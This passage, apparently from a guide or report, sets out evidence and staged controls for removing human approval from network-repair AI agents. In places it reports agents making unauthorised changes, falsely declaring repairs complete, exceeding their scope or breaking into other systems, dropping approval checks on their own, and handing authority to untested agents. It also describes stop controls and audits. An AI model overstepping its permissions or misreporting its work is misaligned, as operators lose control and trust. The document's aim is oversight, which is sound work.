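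AIOpsLab, from Microsoft Research, tests repair as well as diagnosis on running cloud applications. Researchers still use it. *RIVA* (2026), for example, uses it to test an agent that looks for devices whose configuration has drifted from the intended one. But AIOpsLab's original results came from agents that used GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, so they don't show what current models can do.

At the end of 2025, the largest public test of network diagnosis was NIKA, which has 640 incidents covering 54 kinds of fault on emulated networks. *A Network Arena for Benchmarking AI Agents on Network Troubleshooting* (Wang, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) used it to test GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and GPT-OSS. The larger models were better at noticing that something was wrong, but they still had difficulty locating the fault and identifying its cause. The paper also cites a much better result from Alibaba Cloud, whose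 own system located the faulty device in 95.5% of 357 incidents. Even at that rate, the system would pick the wrong device about once in 22 incidents. Alibaba has not published the 357 incidents, so outsiders can't check how hard they were.

*NetConfArena* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested configuration instead of diagnosis. Agents typed manufacturers' real commands into emulated networks with several devices, and hidden tests then checked how the network behaved. Across 3,840 runs, agents with the best models solved many of the tasks, though not reliably in every setting. Agents with weaker models often departed from the specification or gave up after an unexpected response.

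*Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) is the benchmark most relevant to removing approval, because it judges the whole repair. Ten AI models each had an hour to fix faults in running business applications, in 20 tasks and 3,000 runs. To pass, an agent had to restore normal service under continuing traffic, change only what the task allowed, leave protected data intact, and make a repair that survived a restart or a repeat of whatever triggered the fault. GPT-6 Astra had the best result, 64.3% at one of its settings. Averaged over all settings, it passed 59% of its runs, Claude Opus 5.5 passed 54%, and GPT-5.6 Sol, the leader on ITBench-AA, passed 37%. The two benchmarks differ in many ways, but a team can't choose a model for repairs by its diagnosis score.

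Many of the 1,948 failures would be hard to spot in an ordinary operations centre. In 782 of them, the repair was in place when the agent finished but didn't last. In 448, the agent changed a setting it had no permission to change, usually in a different part of the system from the fault. A simpler test might have passed some of these runs. AIOpsLab accepts a repair if every service is running afterwards, and ITBench accepts one if the alert clears.

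Making the right change was not enough to pass either. The agent took every step of the correct repair in 1,638 runs, but only 59% of them passed. In about half of the failed runs, the agent stopped before the service had recovered. In most of the rest, it broke a safety rule, sometimes by changing a setting again after fixing it. An engineer who approves the correct commands and then stops watching would miss both problems.

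Incident-Arena has only 20 tasks, 13 of them on one application, and none involves repairing routers or access points. It also has no human scores, but Fu and colleagues cite a separate test on live databases in which human administrators safely repaired 93.4% of faults, compared with 17.9% for the best automated system.

### Why a good score doesn't justify authority

*From Network Automation to Trustworthy Autonomous Networking in the LLM Era* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), by researchers from Nokia Bell Labs and several universities, argues that an agent's authority to change a network should match what it can work out and what the operator can verify, so better abilities alone do not settle when it may act. Suppose an agent diagnoses nearly every routing fault correctly, but the team has no tool that predicts the effect of a routing change and no tested way to reverse one. The agent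 should still only advise, because a higher benchmark score would supply neither. A less capable agent could reasonably restart access points without approval if other software limits which ones it can restart and how often.

A low score in an emulated network is more useful than a high one, because an agent that fails there is unlikely to do better in a real network. *Toward Agentic SysAdmin* (2026) suggests that agents would be of limited use on live networks because their accuracy was low on NetArena, an earlier network benchmark.

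In the survey that reports the early ITBench scores, Muhammad Bilal, Jon Crowcroft and colleagues also note that a benchmark can show an agent's ability at a task without showing that the agent is safe to deploy. They propose an "assurance contract" for each level of autonomy, which lists what must be in place before an agent works at that level. This table gives a shortened version of the contracts.

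| Survey's level | What the agent may do | Evidence it must collect | Checks it can't bypass | Rollout and records | Signs of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot | Search, summarise, suggest queries | Observations with their sources | Removal of secrets, required citations | Record of the evidence | Finds evidence faster, with few false citations |
| Analyst | Also run diagnostic queries | Several possible causes, and tests that could contradict them | Rules for when to stop and call a person | Report that includes rejected causes | Correct cause on a short list, honest uncertainty |
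| Planner-executor | Also draft changes, and make approved ones of safe kinds | The exact change, its preconditions, its risk, and proof that rollback is ready | Checks of policy and predicted effect | Staged rollout, signed record, period of observation | No broken rules, quick rollback |
| Closed loop | Read and act continuously within narrow limits | What triggered each action, and proof of recovery | Strict limits, constant monitoring, automatic rollback | Signed log, regular audit of repeated actions | Faster repair without new faults |

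Copilot and analyst both correspond to "advise", planner-executor is closest to "act after approval", and closed loop is closest to "act and report". The survey has no separate level for "act unless vetoed in time".

The authors then looked at how much published evidence there was for each level. Of the 185 works they analysed, 28 tested a language model on operations work, and 13 of those described a working system. One of the 13 was a copilot, seven were analysts and five were planner-executors. Four of the planner-executors were tested only in controlled settings such as a sandbox. No study followed a change from proposal through independent verification and execution to rollback, and none demonstrated a closed loop with independent assurance.

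These counts are limited because no second person independently classified the works and, as the authors point out, companies describe some of their systems only in engineering reports or not at all. The contract is also a proposal that nobody has tested as a whole. Still, a team that wants to remove approval can't expect to find the evidence in the literature and will have to produce most of it.

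### Replaying past incidents

In a replay, the agent receives the alerts and measurements from an old incident and proposes a repair, which engineers compare with what they now know about the incident. A team can run hundreds of replays in a day, repeat them for every new version of the agent, and include outages that happen only once in five years.

The main difficulty in testing an agent on past incidents is keeping the answer from it. Reports written after an incident usually state the cause, and engineers' messages during the incident may also reveal it. *CloudIR-Bench* (2026), which tests models on past cloud incidents, removed such sentences before the models saw the reports. Incidents also repeat, so if the team used last year's to improve the agent, it should test on this year's and leave out any that closely match last year's.

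The saved data can also be incomplete. An agent may ask for a reading that nobody took, and if it proposes something the engineers didn't do, the data can't show what would have happened next. A digital twin can supply some of the missing information.

Some replays should have no correct repair, because an agent that always restarts something would do well in a test made up only of real faults. *FaulT-Bench* (2026) gives network agents unreliable user tickets, including some for networks with no fault. Bilal and colleagues suggest deleting a necessary data source from half the incidents and checking whether the agent stops and calls a person in those cases only.

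Engineers should grade the agent's evidence as well as its answer. In *Cloud-OpsBench*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-5 named the correct cause without collecting all the evidence for it in 33.1% of cases on one application and 29.4% on another. Some of those answers may have been good inferences, but others may have been guesses based on what usually goes wrong, which will fail when the cause is unusual.

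### Running the agent in shadow mode

In shadow mode, the agent works on current faults and logs its proposals while engineers do the repairs. The data are complete and up to date, and a wrong proposal harms nobody. However, the agent and the engineers have to work independently. If engineers can see the log, they may follow the agent's proposals, and if the agent can read their ticket notes, it may copy them.

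The agent's proposal and the engineer's decision are hard to compare because only the engineer's is carried out. Suppose the agent had proposed the routing change in request 4127 in shadow mode, but the engineer had decided to wait, and provider A had repaired its own network at 14:50. The agent's change might have prevented half an hour of packet loss, or it might have cut off four offices, and nobody would know which. Two engineers who weren't involved could judge both plans without being told which was the agent's, but their judgment would still be an opinion.

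Agreement between the agent and the engineer also doesn't prove that the agent is right, because both can misread the same graph. Shadow mode is best at finding obviously wrong proposals, such as restarting the wrong device, and at showing how often the agent raises a false alarm. If it finds many of either, the team can stop there without running a more expensive test.

### Why approval logs mislead

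Teams that already require approval have a log of every decision, but a long list of approvals doesn't prove that approval can be removed. Suppose an agent made 240 routing proposals in a year, and engineers later reviewed them all.

| What happened | Proposals | Found to be harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Approved as written, result known | 208 | 1 |
| Approved as written, result not yet known | 8 | Unknown |
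| Approved after an engineer corrected the commands | 12 | 4 |
| Rejected | 12 | 5 |

The log shows 228 approvals out of 240, or 95%, and one harmful change among those that ran, or 0.4%. These figures measure the agent and its approvers together, but the team plans to remove the approvers. Without approval, the nine harmful proposals that engineers corrected or rejected would have run too. That makes 10 harmful proposals out of the 232 with a known result, or 4.3%, about ten times the rate in the log.

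Even the 4.3% figure is uncertain, because rejected changes were never made and their outcomes are unknown. The team can test them in a digital twin or ask an engineer who didn't make the original decision to review them, but some cases will stay doubtful. Leaving out all the doubtful cases would make the agent look better than it is, since engineers reject the worst proposals most often.

An approval doesn't show that the proposal was right, either. The approver may not have read it, as the experiment with Anthropic's testers suggests, or may have made the same mistake as the agent. Some harm also takes time to appear, as with a firewall rule that lets in too much traffic.

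The cases in the log are probably easier than later ones will be, because engineers tend to give an agent simple work first and take over when an incident gets complicated. If 200 of the 240 proposals moved traffic between the same two providers on a quiet afternoon, the log provides little evidence about changes made while half the network is down.

### What counts as a verified clean run

For these reasons, a team should count verified clean runs instead of approvals. A run counts if:

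- the agent wrote the commands and nobody corrected them
- the commands changed only what the class of action allows
- a program other than the agent confirmed that users had their service back, and that it stayed back through the next busy period
- no harm had appeared by a deadline the team set beforehand, such as one day for an access point restart or 30 days for a firewall rule
- evidence collected after the repair still fits the agent's diagnosis.

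The agent's own report can't replace the third condition. In Incident-Arena, agents made only some of the necessary repairs in 595 runs on tasks with several faults, yet declared the job complete in 549 of them.

A corrected or rejected proposal counts as a failure unless an independent engineer finds that it would have done no harm. The team should record needless restarts separately, as neither clean runs nor failures, because the $2,000 loss in the earlier example was based on a worse outcome. If needless restarts become more frequent, the agent's diagnoses are getting worse, even though nothing serious has happened yet.

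### How many clean runs are enough

A system with no recorded failures may still have a failure rate above zero. If the true rate of harmful proposals is p and proposals are independent, the chance of n harmless proposals in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on p is the value at which that chance falls to 5%.

```
(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05,  so  p ≈ 3/n
```

After 30 clean runs, the upper limit on the agent's failure rate is about 10%, and after 300 it is about 1%. An agent with a failure rate above the limit would have had less than a 5% chance of completing that many runs without a failure. This doesn't mean the agent is 95% likely to be safe, because that probability also depends on what the team knew about it beforehand.

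A team needs 3 ÷ 0.034, or about 90, clean runs to bring the limit down to the break-even rate for restarts. If it restarts 60 access points a month, that takes six weeks. Routing changes need 3 ÷ 0.003, or about 1,000, clean runs. At 20 changes a month, that takes just over four years.

One failure makes the limit worse by more than half, from about 3/n to about 4.7/n.

| Failures | 95% upper limit | Restarts needed | Routing changes needed | Time for routing at 20 a month |
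|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 90 | 1,000 | 4 years |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 140 | 1,600 | 6½ years |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 185 | 2,100 | 9 years |
| 3 | 7.8/n | 230 | 2,600 | 11 years |

The most practical way to shorten the wait for routing is to reduce the damage a wrong change can do. If staged rollout and automatic rollback cut the average loss from $2 million to $200,000, the break-even rate rises from 0.3% to about 3%. The team would then need about 100 clean runs, which would take five months. The team would also have to show that the safeguards limit the loss, for instance by deliberately making bad changes on a test network and timing the recovery.

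Counting runs doesn't help with very rare disasters. In the earlier example, one harmful routing change in a hundred cost $101 million. If 1% of proposals are harmful, a disaster of that size comes from one proposal in 10,000. Showing that the rate is lower than this would take 30,000 clean runs, or 125 years.

### What weakens or voids the count

The limits in the table assume that the team chose the number of runs beforehand. Suppose the true rate for restarts is exactly 3.4%, so the agent shouldn't pass. A team that runs 90 restarts and accepts only a perfect record will pass it by luck about 4% of the time. If the team instead responds to a failure by extending the test to 140 runs, then to 185 and then to 230, using the table each time, the chance of wrongly passing the agent rises to about 10%.

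It is worse to reset the count after each failure and wait for 90 clean runs in a row, because an agent that gets one restart in 20 wrong will eventually pass, after about 2,000 restarts on average. The team should write down the number of runs and permitted failures before it starts. Alternatively, it can use a sequential test, a statistical method designed for checking results repeatedly, but these tests usually need more runs to pass an agent that has had no failures.

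Ninety restarts may not be 90 independent tests, because failures can be correlated. Suppose the restarts came from 15 incidents, with six access points in each, and the agent made one diagnosis per incident. If it had misdiagnosed an incident, all six restarts would have been wrong together. Cautiously counting these as 15 runs gives a limit of about 18% instead of 3.3%. The true limit is probably between the two, but we can't tell where from a record with no failures.

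The team's count may not hold after the network changes, because new access points, new firmware or a second internet provider can each create a fault the agent has never handled. Unrecorded changes can do the same, as at the company whose 40,000 sites were supposed to be identical but were not.

Changing the model, its instructions or its tools produces a different agent. Fu and colleagues found that models given the same tasks failed in different ways. The two GPT-6 models ran out of time in a quarter to a third of their failures. Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5.1 and three others made changes they weren't allowed to make in a similar share of theirs. A new model can therefore do better on average and still make a mistake the old one never made, perhaps one the team's safeguards weren't designed for.

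AI companies now replace their models every few months, and some hosted models change without the customer doing anything, so no version is likely to last the four years that 1,000 routing changes would take. For routing changes with the original $2 million loss, live experience alone will therefore never justify removing approval, however well the agent performs.

### Borrowing evidence from elsewhere

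Live runs are slow to collect, so a team will want to count evidence from similar actions or earlier versions. It can do so only if the same mistakes would occur with the current action and version.

**Similar actions.** A team should calculate a separate limit for each group of similar actions, and combine groups only if an engineer can explain why they would fail in the same way. Suppose a team has 1,000 clean routing changes, of which 950 moved traffic between two providers and 50 edited filters that decide which routes to accept. All 1,000 together give a limit of 0.3%, but the filter changes alone give about 6%, and they may be the most likely to go wrong.

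Some of the evidence can carry over. If the same executor restarts access points and switches, its record of running exactly the approved commands on the right device applies to both. But the agent's record of diagnosing access points is weak evidence that it can diagnose switches. An agent that diagnoses faults well may also choose bad repairs. Fu and colleagues cite a study of cloud faults in which 39.5% to 62% of correctly diagnosed incidents received an invalid repair.

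**Earlier versions.** One proposal is to discount old runs, so that 1,000 clean runs by the previous version might count as 200. This gives a limit of 1.5%, but the discount is a guess, and a team in a hurry will count too many of the old runs. It's better to replay the old cases with the new version. If the new version proposes the same commands in 980 of 1,000 cases, the team can still learn something about those cases from the recorded outcomes, and engineers can review the other 20. Each case needs several replays because language models can answer the same question differently each time. Replaying old cases also can't show how the new version will handle a fault that neither version has encountered.

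**Other organisations.** A vendor may report a million successful repairs for its customers. That would be good evidence that its software rarely crashes or targets the wrong device. The buyer should also ask how many repairs the software proposed, how many of those people rejected or corrected, how long the vendor waited for harm to appear before counting a repair as successful, and which version of the software made the repairs. Without those answers, the vendor's figure has the same faults as an approval log.

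### Agents that exceed their authority

These counts all measure whether the agent does its assigned work well. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both reported that some of their most capable agents had exceeded their authorised scope, and in some cases had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. A record of competent repairs may not reveal this kind of failure, because the agent may never have been in a situation where exceeding its authority would have helped it finish the job.

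Agents are more likely to overstep their limits when their instructions are vague. Fu and colleagues cite a study in which coding agents given incomplete instructions for operations work overstepped a limit in 56% to 68% of runs. A team can test for this on an isolated network by giving the agent a repair it can't complete with its own permissions and leaving an unused administrator password in a file it can read. The agent should stop and call an engineer. On the live network, the team should log every attempt that permissions or the policy check blocks, and investigate each one as it would a harmful change.

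## Removing approval step by step, and restoring it

However good an agent's record is, someone with authority over the network still has to give it permission to act alone, and must be able to withdraw that permission. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that developers can choose how much autonomy an agent has, instead of treating it as an inevitable result of greater ability. Under the scheme in *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026), an organisation can lower an agent's permission by a level when operating conditions change, without reassessing its capability. A network team might do this for a fortnight while electricians rewire a building.

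### Four stages for one class of action

The agent starts in shadow mode. Next, an engineer approves each action. After that, the agent announces each action and goes ahead unless somebody vetoes it in time. Finally, it acts alone and reports what it did.

*Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a proposed way of recording work that people share with agents, has a similar sequence without the veto window. It lists evidence to keep for each promotion, such as how often people override the agent and whether its results hold up across shifts and teams. It leaves the thresholds to each organisation.

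Before each move, the team should write down the evidence it requires, the limits on the agent, the manager who owns the decision, and a review date. The permission should lapse on a set date unless the owner renews it. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, adds that a permission can't outlast the evidence it depends on. If the team tested the stop control in March and the test is valid for six months, a permission granted in June ends in September.

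A person should approve each promotion, but demotion should happen without waiting for a person's decision. *The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) proposes this for each of an agent's skills. Its small pilot tested how to score and improve an agent's output, so it provides no evidence that the promotion rules work. The reasoning is still sound because a harmful action costs much more than an unnecessary approval. In the invented restart example, one harmful restart costs $2,000, as much as about 80 unnecessary approvals at about $25 each.

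### The access point restart, stage by stage

Suppose a team handles 60 access point restarts a month, and no law or contract requires a person to approve each one. Its plan could look like this.

| Stage | Evidence needed first | Limits | Owner | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow mode | Good results on past incidents, including some that needed no restart | Agent can only read | Wireless team lead | After four weeks |
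| Approval of each restart | About 60 shadow proposals, none of them harmful | One access point per request | Wireless team lead | After 90 restarts or three months |
| Veto window | About 90 verified clean runs from separate incidents, no harmful runs, and a tested stop control | Two minutes' notice, working hours only, one device at a time, at most three restarts an hour | Head of network operations | After 30 restarts |
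| Action with a report | 30 more clean runs | Same device and hourly limits, at any time of day | Head of network operations | Every three months; permission lapses after six |

"One device at a time" means the executor waits for users to reconnect before it restarts another device. The neighbouring access points must also be working, so that people on the floor can connect to them during the restart. The hourly cap stops the agent from restarting access points throughout a building when the real fault is in a switch. A third restart of the same device in a day needs approval, because the first two evidently didn't solve the problem.

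The agent should not restart anything during another incident that could explain the fault, or while an engineer is working on the same equipment. A large company nearly always has some incident open, so a ban during any incident would leave the agent idle. The rule could be limited to incidents at the same site and those affecting a service every access point depends on, such as login.

During the approval stage, the team should watch how approvers behave as well as what the agent proposes. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns of cases where engineers approve more proposals without changes while rollbacks become more frequent. That combination suggests that the engineers are reading less carefully, so it counts against promotion.

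Even 90 verified clean runs don't fully predict how the agent will perform without approval. Some access points recover by themselves while a request waits in the queue, and the engineer then rejects the restart. Without that wait, the agent will restart those devices too, so the share of needless restarts may rise. The veto stage is the first chance to measure any increase.

A veto window is a weak permanent safeguard for restarts. In the invented example, a two-minute delay costs about $4 per restart. If 1% of restarts are harmful, stopping all of them would save an average of $20 per restart. So the window is worthwhile only if people stop more than a fifth of the harmful restarts, and the threshold is higher once the time they spend reading notices is counted. With a five-minute window, they would have to stop more than half. Few engineers will reliably open a notice, read it and decide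 within two minutes, so the window works best as a short trial while someone on shift has agreed to watch for notices.

The two minutes should begin only when the messaging system confirms delivery, since the fault may have cut off the recipient. If the log shows that most notices were still unopened at the deadline, the agent has in effect been at "act and report" already, and the owner needs to know that.

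The process takes about twelve weeks. At 60 restarts a month, removing approval then saves about $1,500 a month, which might not cover the cost of building the safeguards. The case for removing approval is much stronger if several classes of action share the same safeguards, or if restart requests delay more urgent ones in the approval queue.

### When approval comes back

The team should also write the rules for restoring approval before removing it for the first time, because people tend to argue for exceptions once they rely on the agent.

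| Event | What happens |
|---|---|
| A harmful restart | Every restart needs approval again, at once |
| More than three needless restarts in the last 30 | Every restart needs approval until engineers have found the reason |
| A new model, new instructions or new tools | Every restart needs approval until the new version has qualified |
| A failure in monitoring or the stop control | The agent restarts nothing |
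| Harmful actions in several classes | The agent only advises, in every class |

Needless restarts should be judged by their rate, since a single one is weak evidence of a problem. Weber and Taneja also use a rate, so that ordinary variation doesn't move an agent back and forth between levels. If 5% of an agent's restarts are normally needless, a batch of 30 will include more than three needless ones by chance about 6% of the time. If the share has risen to 20%, a batch will include more than three about 88% of the time.

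*ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing robots in places such as care homes, also matches the response to the severity of the incident. A departure from procedure that hurts nobody goes into the log. A minor injury or a near miss automatically suspends the robot's permission, and a serious injury revokes it. A network team could treat a blocked attempt to restart the wrong device as a near miss.

After a harmful restart, engineers have to find the cause. *R-BED* requires someone outside the repair team to verify the repair in high-consequence cases. It also requires at least one change to the evaluation, because the old tests missed the fault. If the repair changes the agent, the new version needs its own evidence. If nobody finds a cause, the failure stays in the record and the agent needs about 140 runs instead of 90. After a second harmful restart in a year, the owner should review the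 full history of every version, since an unreliable agent can eventually pass if each failure resets its record.

Model changes cause more trouble in practice. *Soei* (2026), a design for supervising coding agents, demotes an agent automatically if repeated tests or live results get worse after an upgrade. For restarts, it is safer to require approval again before those results arrive. But if the supplier replaces the model every four months, and each version spends eight weeks in the approval and veto stages, the agent acts alone only about half the time.

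The team can shorten this by running the new version in shadow mode while the old one still does the work. When both propose the same restart for the same reason, the result of the real restart is evidence about both. The team can decide in advance how many of these matches count towards the 90.

### Why the routing change stays under approval

In the invented example, approval of routing changes is worthwhile, and no version of the agent is likely to stay in use long enough to complete the roughly 1,000 clean runs needed to justify removing approval. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* says that when an action happens too rarely to supply enough evidence, its local record can't justify wider autonomy, even if every result has been clean. Successful restarts don't count towards the record for routing changes, because the guide calls for a separate record for each class of action.

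A veto window would be a poor compromise. With a 15-minute window, a sound routing change would wait as long as it does now for approval. If the engineer were asleep or couldn't be reached, even a bad change would go ahead without anyone having looked at it.

Much of the time an agent saves doesn't depend on removing this approval. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes an agent that AWS engineers use to investigate faults in Kiro, the company's coding tool. One Sunday an alarm went off at 2:33 a.m. By 2:46 the agent had written a diagnosis with evidence and a recommended next step, and the engineer on call decided what to do. Of the agent's tool calls, 96.9% read data, and the team can require approval for the rest. This is one well-chosen incident in a company's account of its own product, but the same division of work would suit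 routing.

The team can revisit the decision if staged rollout and tested rollback reduce the possible loss enough to make the required number of clean runs achievable. The team would then consider a narrower class of action, perhaps moving one office's outgoing traffic between two healthy providers, and every other routing change would still need approval.

### Malik's account of Azure's network

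Malik's two 2026 papers on the Azure network give the most detailed published account of removing approval in network operations. Malik defines five levels of autonomy.

| Malik's level | What the agent does | Nearest autonomy level here |
|---|---|---|
| 0, advisory | Suggests actions that a person carries out | Advise |
| 1, supervised | Acts once a person has approved | Act after approval |
| 2, monitored | Acts alone, and a person reviews the result | Act and report |
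| 3, autonomous | Acts without people for approved categories of incident | Act and report, with less review |
| 4, self-improving | Also refines its own procedures | No equivalent |

Five measures determine promotion: the share of incidents resolved correctly without people, how long resolution takes, the share of actions that were unnecessary or wrong, how often the system rolls back a repair, and how often people override the agent. The agent must meet a threshold on all five for a minimum period. If it fails too often in one category of incident, it drops to a lower level for that category. If failures rise across all categories, the whole system can fall back to giving advice. A pattern of overrides leads to a review.

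The override rate stops being a useful measure once an agent is promoted to level 3. Hardly anyone is then in a position to override the agent, so a low rate no longer means that people agree with it. Level 4 adds another problem: the agent rewrites its own procedures, so it is no longer quite the same agent that was promoted.

The second paper, *From Reactive to Autonomous*, describes the change, which took about 18 months. Malik and colleagues spent three months standardising rules, four introducing AI recommendations, five transferring authority to the agents and six extending their coverage. Malik advises starting with frequent, simple incidents, because they supply plenty of data and a mistake does little damage.

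While people still made the decisions, 94% of the AI's recommendations were accurate. The organisation still asked for extensive demonstrations and a detailed safety analysis before it let the agents act alone. The agents began with 12 categories of incident and covered 47 after six months. They resolved 96.6% of qualifying incidents without people, in an average of 5 minutes, compared with 10.2 hours for common incidents beforehand. Malik reports that no autonomous action caused an incident of severity 1 or 2, the most serious grades. Engineers got back 40% of their on-call time for other work.

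### How far the Azure figures go

Malik works for the company whose system he describes, and no outsider has checked the figures. This is normal for industry reports, and an outsider could hardly have obtained the data. Without an outside check, however, the definitions matter a great deal, and the papers omit several of them.

Malik presents the organisation's hesitation at 94% accuracy as a problem of trust, but it may have been reasonable, depending on how many of the 6% of recommendations that were wrong would have done harm. In the invented restart example, approval is worthwhile if more than 3.4% of proposals are harmful. By that threshold, approval would still have been worth keeping if slightly more than half of the wrong recommendations would have done harm.

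The safety record is hard to interpret without the number of autonomous actions, which neither paper gives. With no severe incidents in 1,000 actions, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3%, compared with 0.0006% if there were 500,000 actions. The network had about 3,000 incidents a day, so the number of autonomous actions could be large, but Malik doesn't say how many incidents qualified. The record also leaves out less severe harm.

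Even if the total is large, there could be little evidence for some categories. The agents gained 35 new categories in six months. A category with three incidents a month would have produced only 18 runs in that time, and 18 clean runs leave an upper limit of about 15% on the failure rate. Malik requires sustained performance for a minimum period but doesn't publish the period or any threshold, so readers can't tell whether a rare category had to wait longer.

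*ARC* publishes its thresholds for robots, which it describes as unvalidated proposals. A robot needs at least 400 supervised hours, with no more than 0.25 interventions per 100 hours, which allows one intervention in 400 hours. But that record is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.2 interventions per 100 hours, nearly five times the limit.

The 96.6% success rate depends on which incidents qualify. In Malik's design, one agent decides whether the system can handle an incident. If that agent passed more of the difficult incidents to people, the success rate would rise even if the repairs were no better.

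The time saving has a similar weakness, because the 5 minutes covers only incidents that the agents resolved alone. If the other 3.4% still took 10.2 hours, the average for all qualifying incidents would be about 26 minutes. That would still be a very large improvement, but over a largely manual process. Measuring the effect of removing approval would require comparing the autonomous period with the months when agents recommended repairs and people approved them.

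Malik's papers stand out partly because there is so little comparable work. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026) examined 22 systems that use language models. Fourteen only advised, and six chose what data to read but changed nothing. The other two acted alone within limits: STRATUS, which was evaluated on benchmarks, and Nissist, which its developers tested with 20 on-call engineers and five incidents. The strongest evidence in the survey comes from Narya, which predates such agents and takes preventive action to protect virtual machines. Its developers were able to measure real outcomes for fifteen months because Narya had few permitted actions and a clear measure of success, advantages that an access point restart shares.

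### Supervising an agent that no longer asks

**Random audits.** A program should pick ten restarts a month at random, and an engineer should judge each one from the original readings before opening the agent's report. If a tenth of all restarts are needless, ten audits have a 65% chance of including at least one, and three months of audits have a 96% chance. Auditing only the restarts that went wrong would miss the needless ones that caused no problems. *R-BED* also treats a shortage of reviewers as a reason to escalate, because a signal isn't being monitored if nobody reads it. If the audits stop because the team is busy, the permission should be suspended.

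**Alerts on unusual actions.** A limit of three restarts an hour still allows 72 a day, and this team normally has two a day. An alert at eight restarts a day would catch repeated restarts that stay within the hourly limit. The team should also get an alert if the agent restarts a model of access point it has never handled, tries something its permissions block, or goes silent for longer than usual.

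Anyone on shift should be able to use a stop control to halt the agent without approval from the agent or a manager. The control should remove the executor's access to the devices, because a malfunctioning agent may not respond to an instruction. A restart turns the power off and then on, so a stop between the two commands would leave an access point without power. The executor should therefore finish any restart it has begun and reject the next. The team should test the control every month on a spare device and time how long the stop takes.

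**Recovery drills.** Few organisations seem to have practised recovering from an AI incident. Faye (2026), in *Human in the loop is not yet an AI agent recovery plan*, reports on a theCUBE Research study of 25 technology and security leaders. Nineteen had agents in production, and none of those let agents take high-risk actions without a person involved. Only 4 of the 25 had run a test of an incident involving AI, and 11 admitted gaps in their ability to reconstruct what an agent had done across different systems. The sample is tiny, but the gaps in reconstruction suggest a useful exercise. One engineer turns off the agent, and another uses the switches' logs to work out which access points lost power that week. They then compare the list with the agent's reports.

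### Whether people keep watching

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use Claude Code and other agents built on Claude, concludes that as users gain experience, they move from approving each action to watching the agent and stepping in. New users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The more experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, where a turn is the work the agent does before it stops.

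This is encouraging, but the study measured interruptions, not the harm they prevented. Anthropic classified 32% of interruptions as giving missing technical context or corrections, and 17% as responses to Claude being slow, hanging or doing too much. People who reach 750 sessions are also unlikely to be typical of those who started, and Anthropic notes that they may be attempting harder work. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* objects that even experienced users let more than 90% of steps proceed uninterrupted.

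Anthropic's data on customers' own agents suggest that more complex work gets less supervision. Some form of human involvement appeared in 87% of the simplest tool calls and 67% of the most complex ones.

Other researchers found lower rates of interruption in *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real coding sessions, where users interrupted Claude Code in 3.5% to 5.2% of turns, depending on how they were working. Users more often corrected it after it had finished. The agent asked for clarification in only about 3% of turns, much less than Anthropic had reported, so a team shouldn't count on an agent to stop itself when it is unsure.

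An engineer also needs time to interrupt an action. She could step in during a long investigation or between the stages of a rollout, but a restart is over before she has read the notice. Anthropic argues that rules requiring people to approve every action create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. That may well be true of restarts, provided that audits and alerts catch the mistakes that engineers have no time to stop.

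### Loss of skill

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a problem that control rooms already had. Designers automate the easy work and leave people to take over when something unusual happens, so people have to do the hardest part of the job with less practice than they used to get. She added that an automated plant may run well at first because its operators learned their skills by hand, but that the next generation of operators won't have had that chance.

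Later evidence suggests that some skills fade faster than others. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots' ability to control the aircraft by hand was mostly intact, but they had more trouble keeping track of where they were, deciding what to do next and recognising failed instruments. Similarly, a network engineer will probably remember how to restart an access point but may get worse at judging whether to restart it.

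A 2025 study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues found a possible decline in doctors' skills within months of four Polish clinics introducing AI to help spot growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without the AI, doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of patients before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so other changes at the clinics may explain part of the difference.

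Malik mentions the worry about lost skills and suggests redefining the engineer's job as teaching and governing AI. That may help morale, but it doesn't give engineers practice in finding faults. Bainbridge suggested that operators take manual control for a short time in every shift, or train on a simulator if that isn't possible. She warned, though, that a simulator can't reproduce faults nobody has thought of.

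The wireless team could send one fault in ten, chosen at random, to an engineer who diagnoses it without seeing the agent's diagnosis. At six faults a month and about $35 each, this would cost around $210 a month. The agent can work on the same faults in shadow mode, so the team also gets a fresh comparison of the agent and the engineer. New engineers should do more of these diagnoses than experienced ones.

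### Authority that grows without a decision

Malik calls it "authority creep" when an autonomous system gradually takes actions beyond the scope people have validated. This usually happens without a malfunction. For example, somebody raises the hourly cap on a busy day and forgets to lower it, or a supplier adds a feature to a tool the agent already uses. Or a new building opens, and its access points are added to the list automatically.

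Some products are designed to loosen their own checks. *Hedwig* (2026) describes a coding agent that learns from its user's decisions. In a test with a simulated user who approved 95% of requests, the agent inferred that the user wanted fewer interruptions and stopped asking for approval of low-risk plans, although the user had never decided to give up that check. It still asked for approval of riskier work, such as changes to security-sensitive files.

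An agent can also pass its authority to another agent. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) puts the power to delegate at a higher level than the power to act alone. Without that distinction, an agent with permission to restart access points could hand the job to a second agent that nobody has tested.

The remedy is a register of permissions that only the owners can change. Each entry gives the class of action, its limits, the version of the agent and the date the permission expires. Once a month, a program compares the register with what the agent's accounts can do and what the agent has done. Any difference suspends the permission until the owner removes the extra authority or signs for it. The expiry date also ends permissions that nobody remembers.

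### Responsibility for a restart nobody approved

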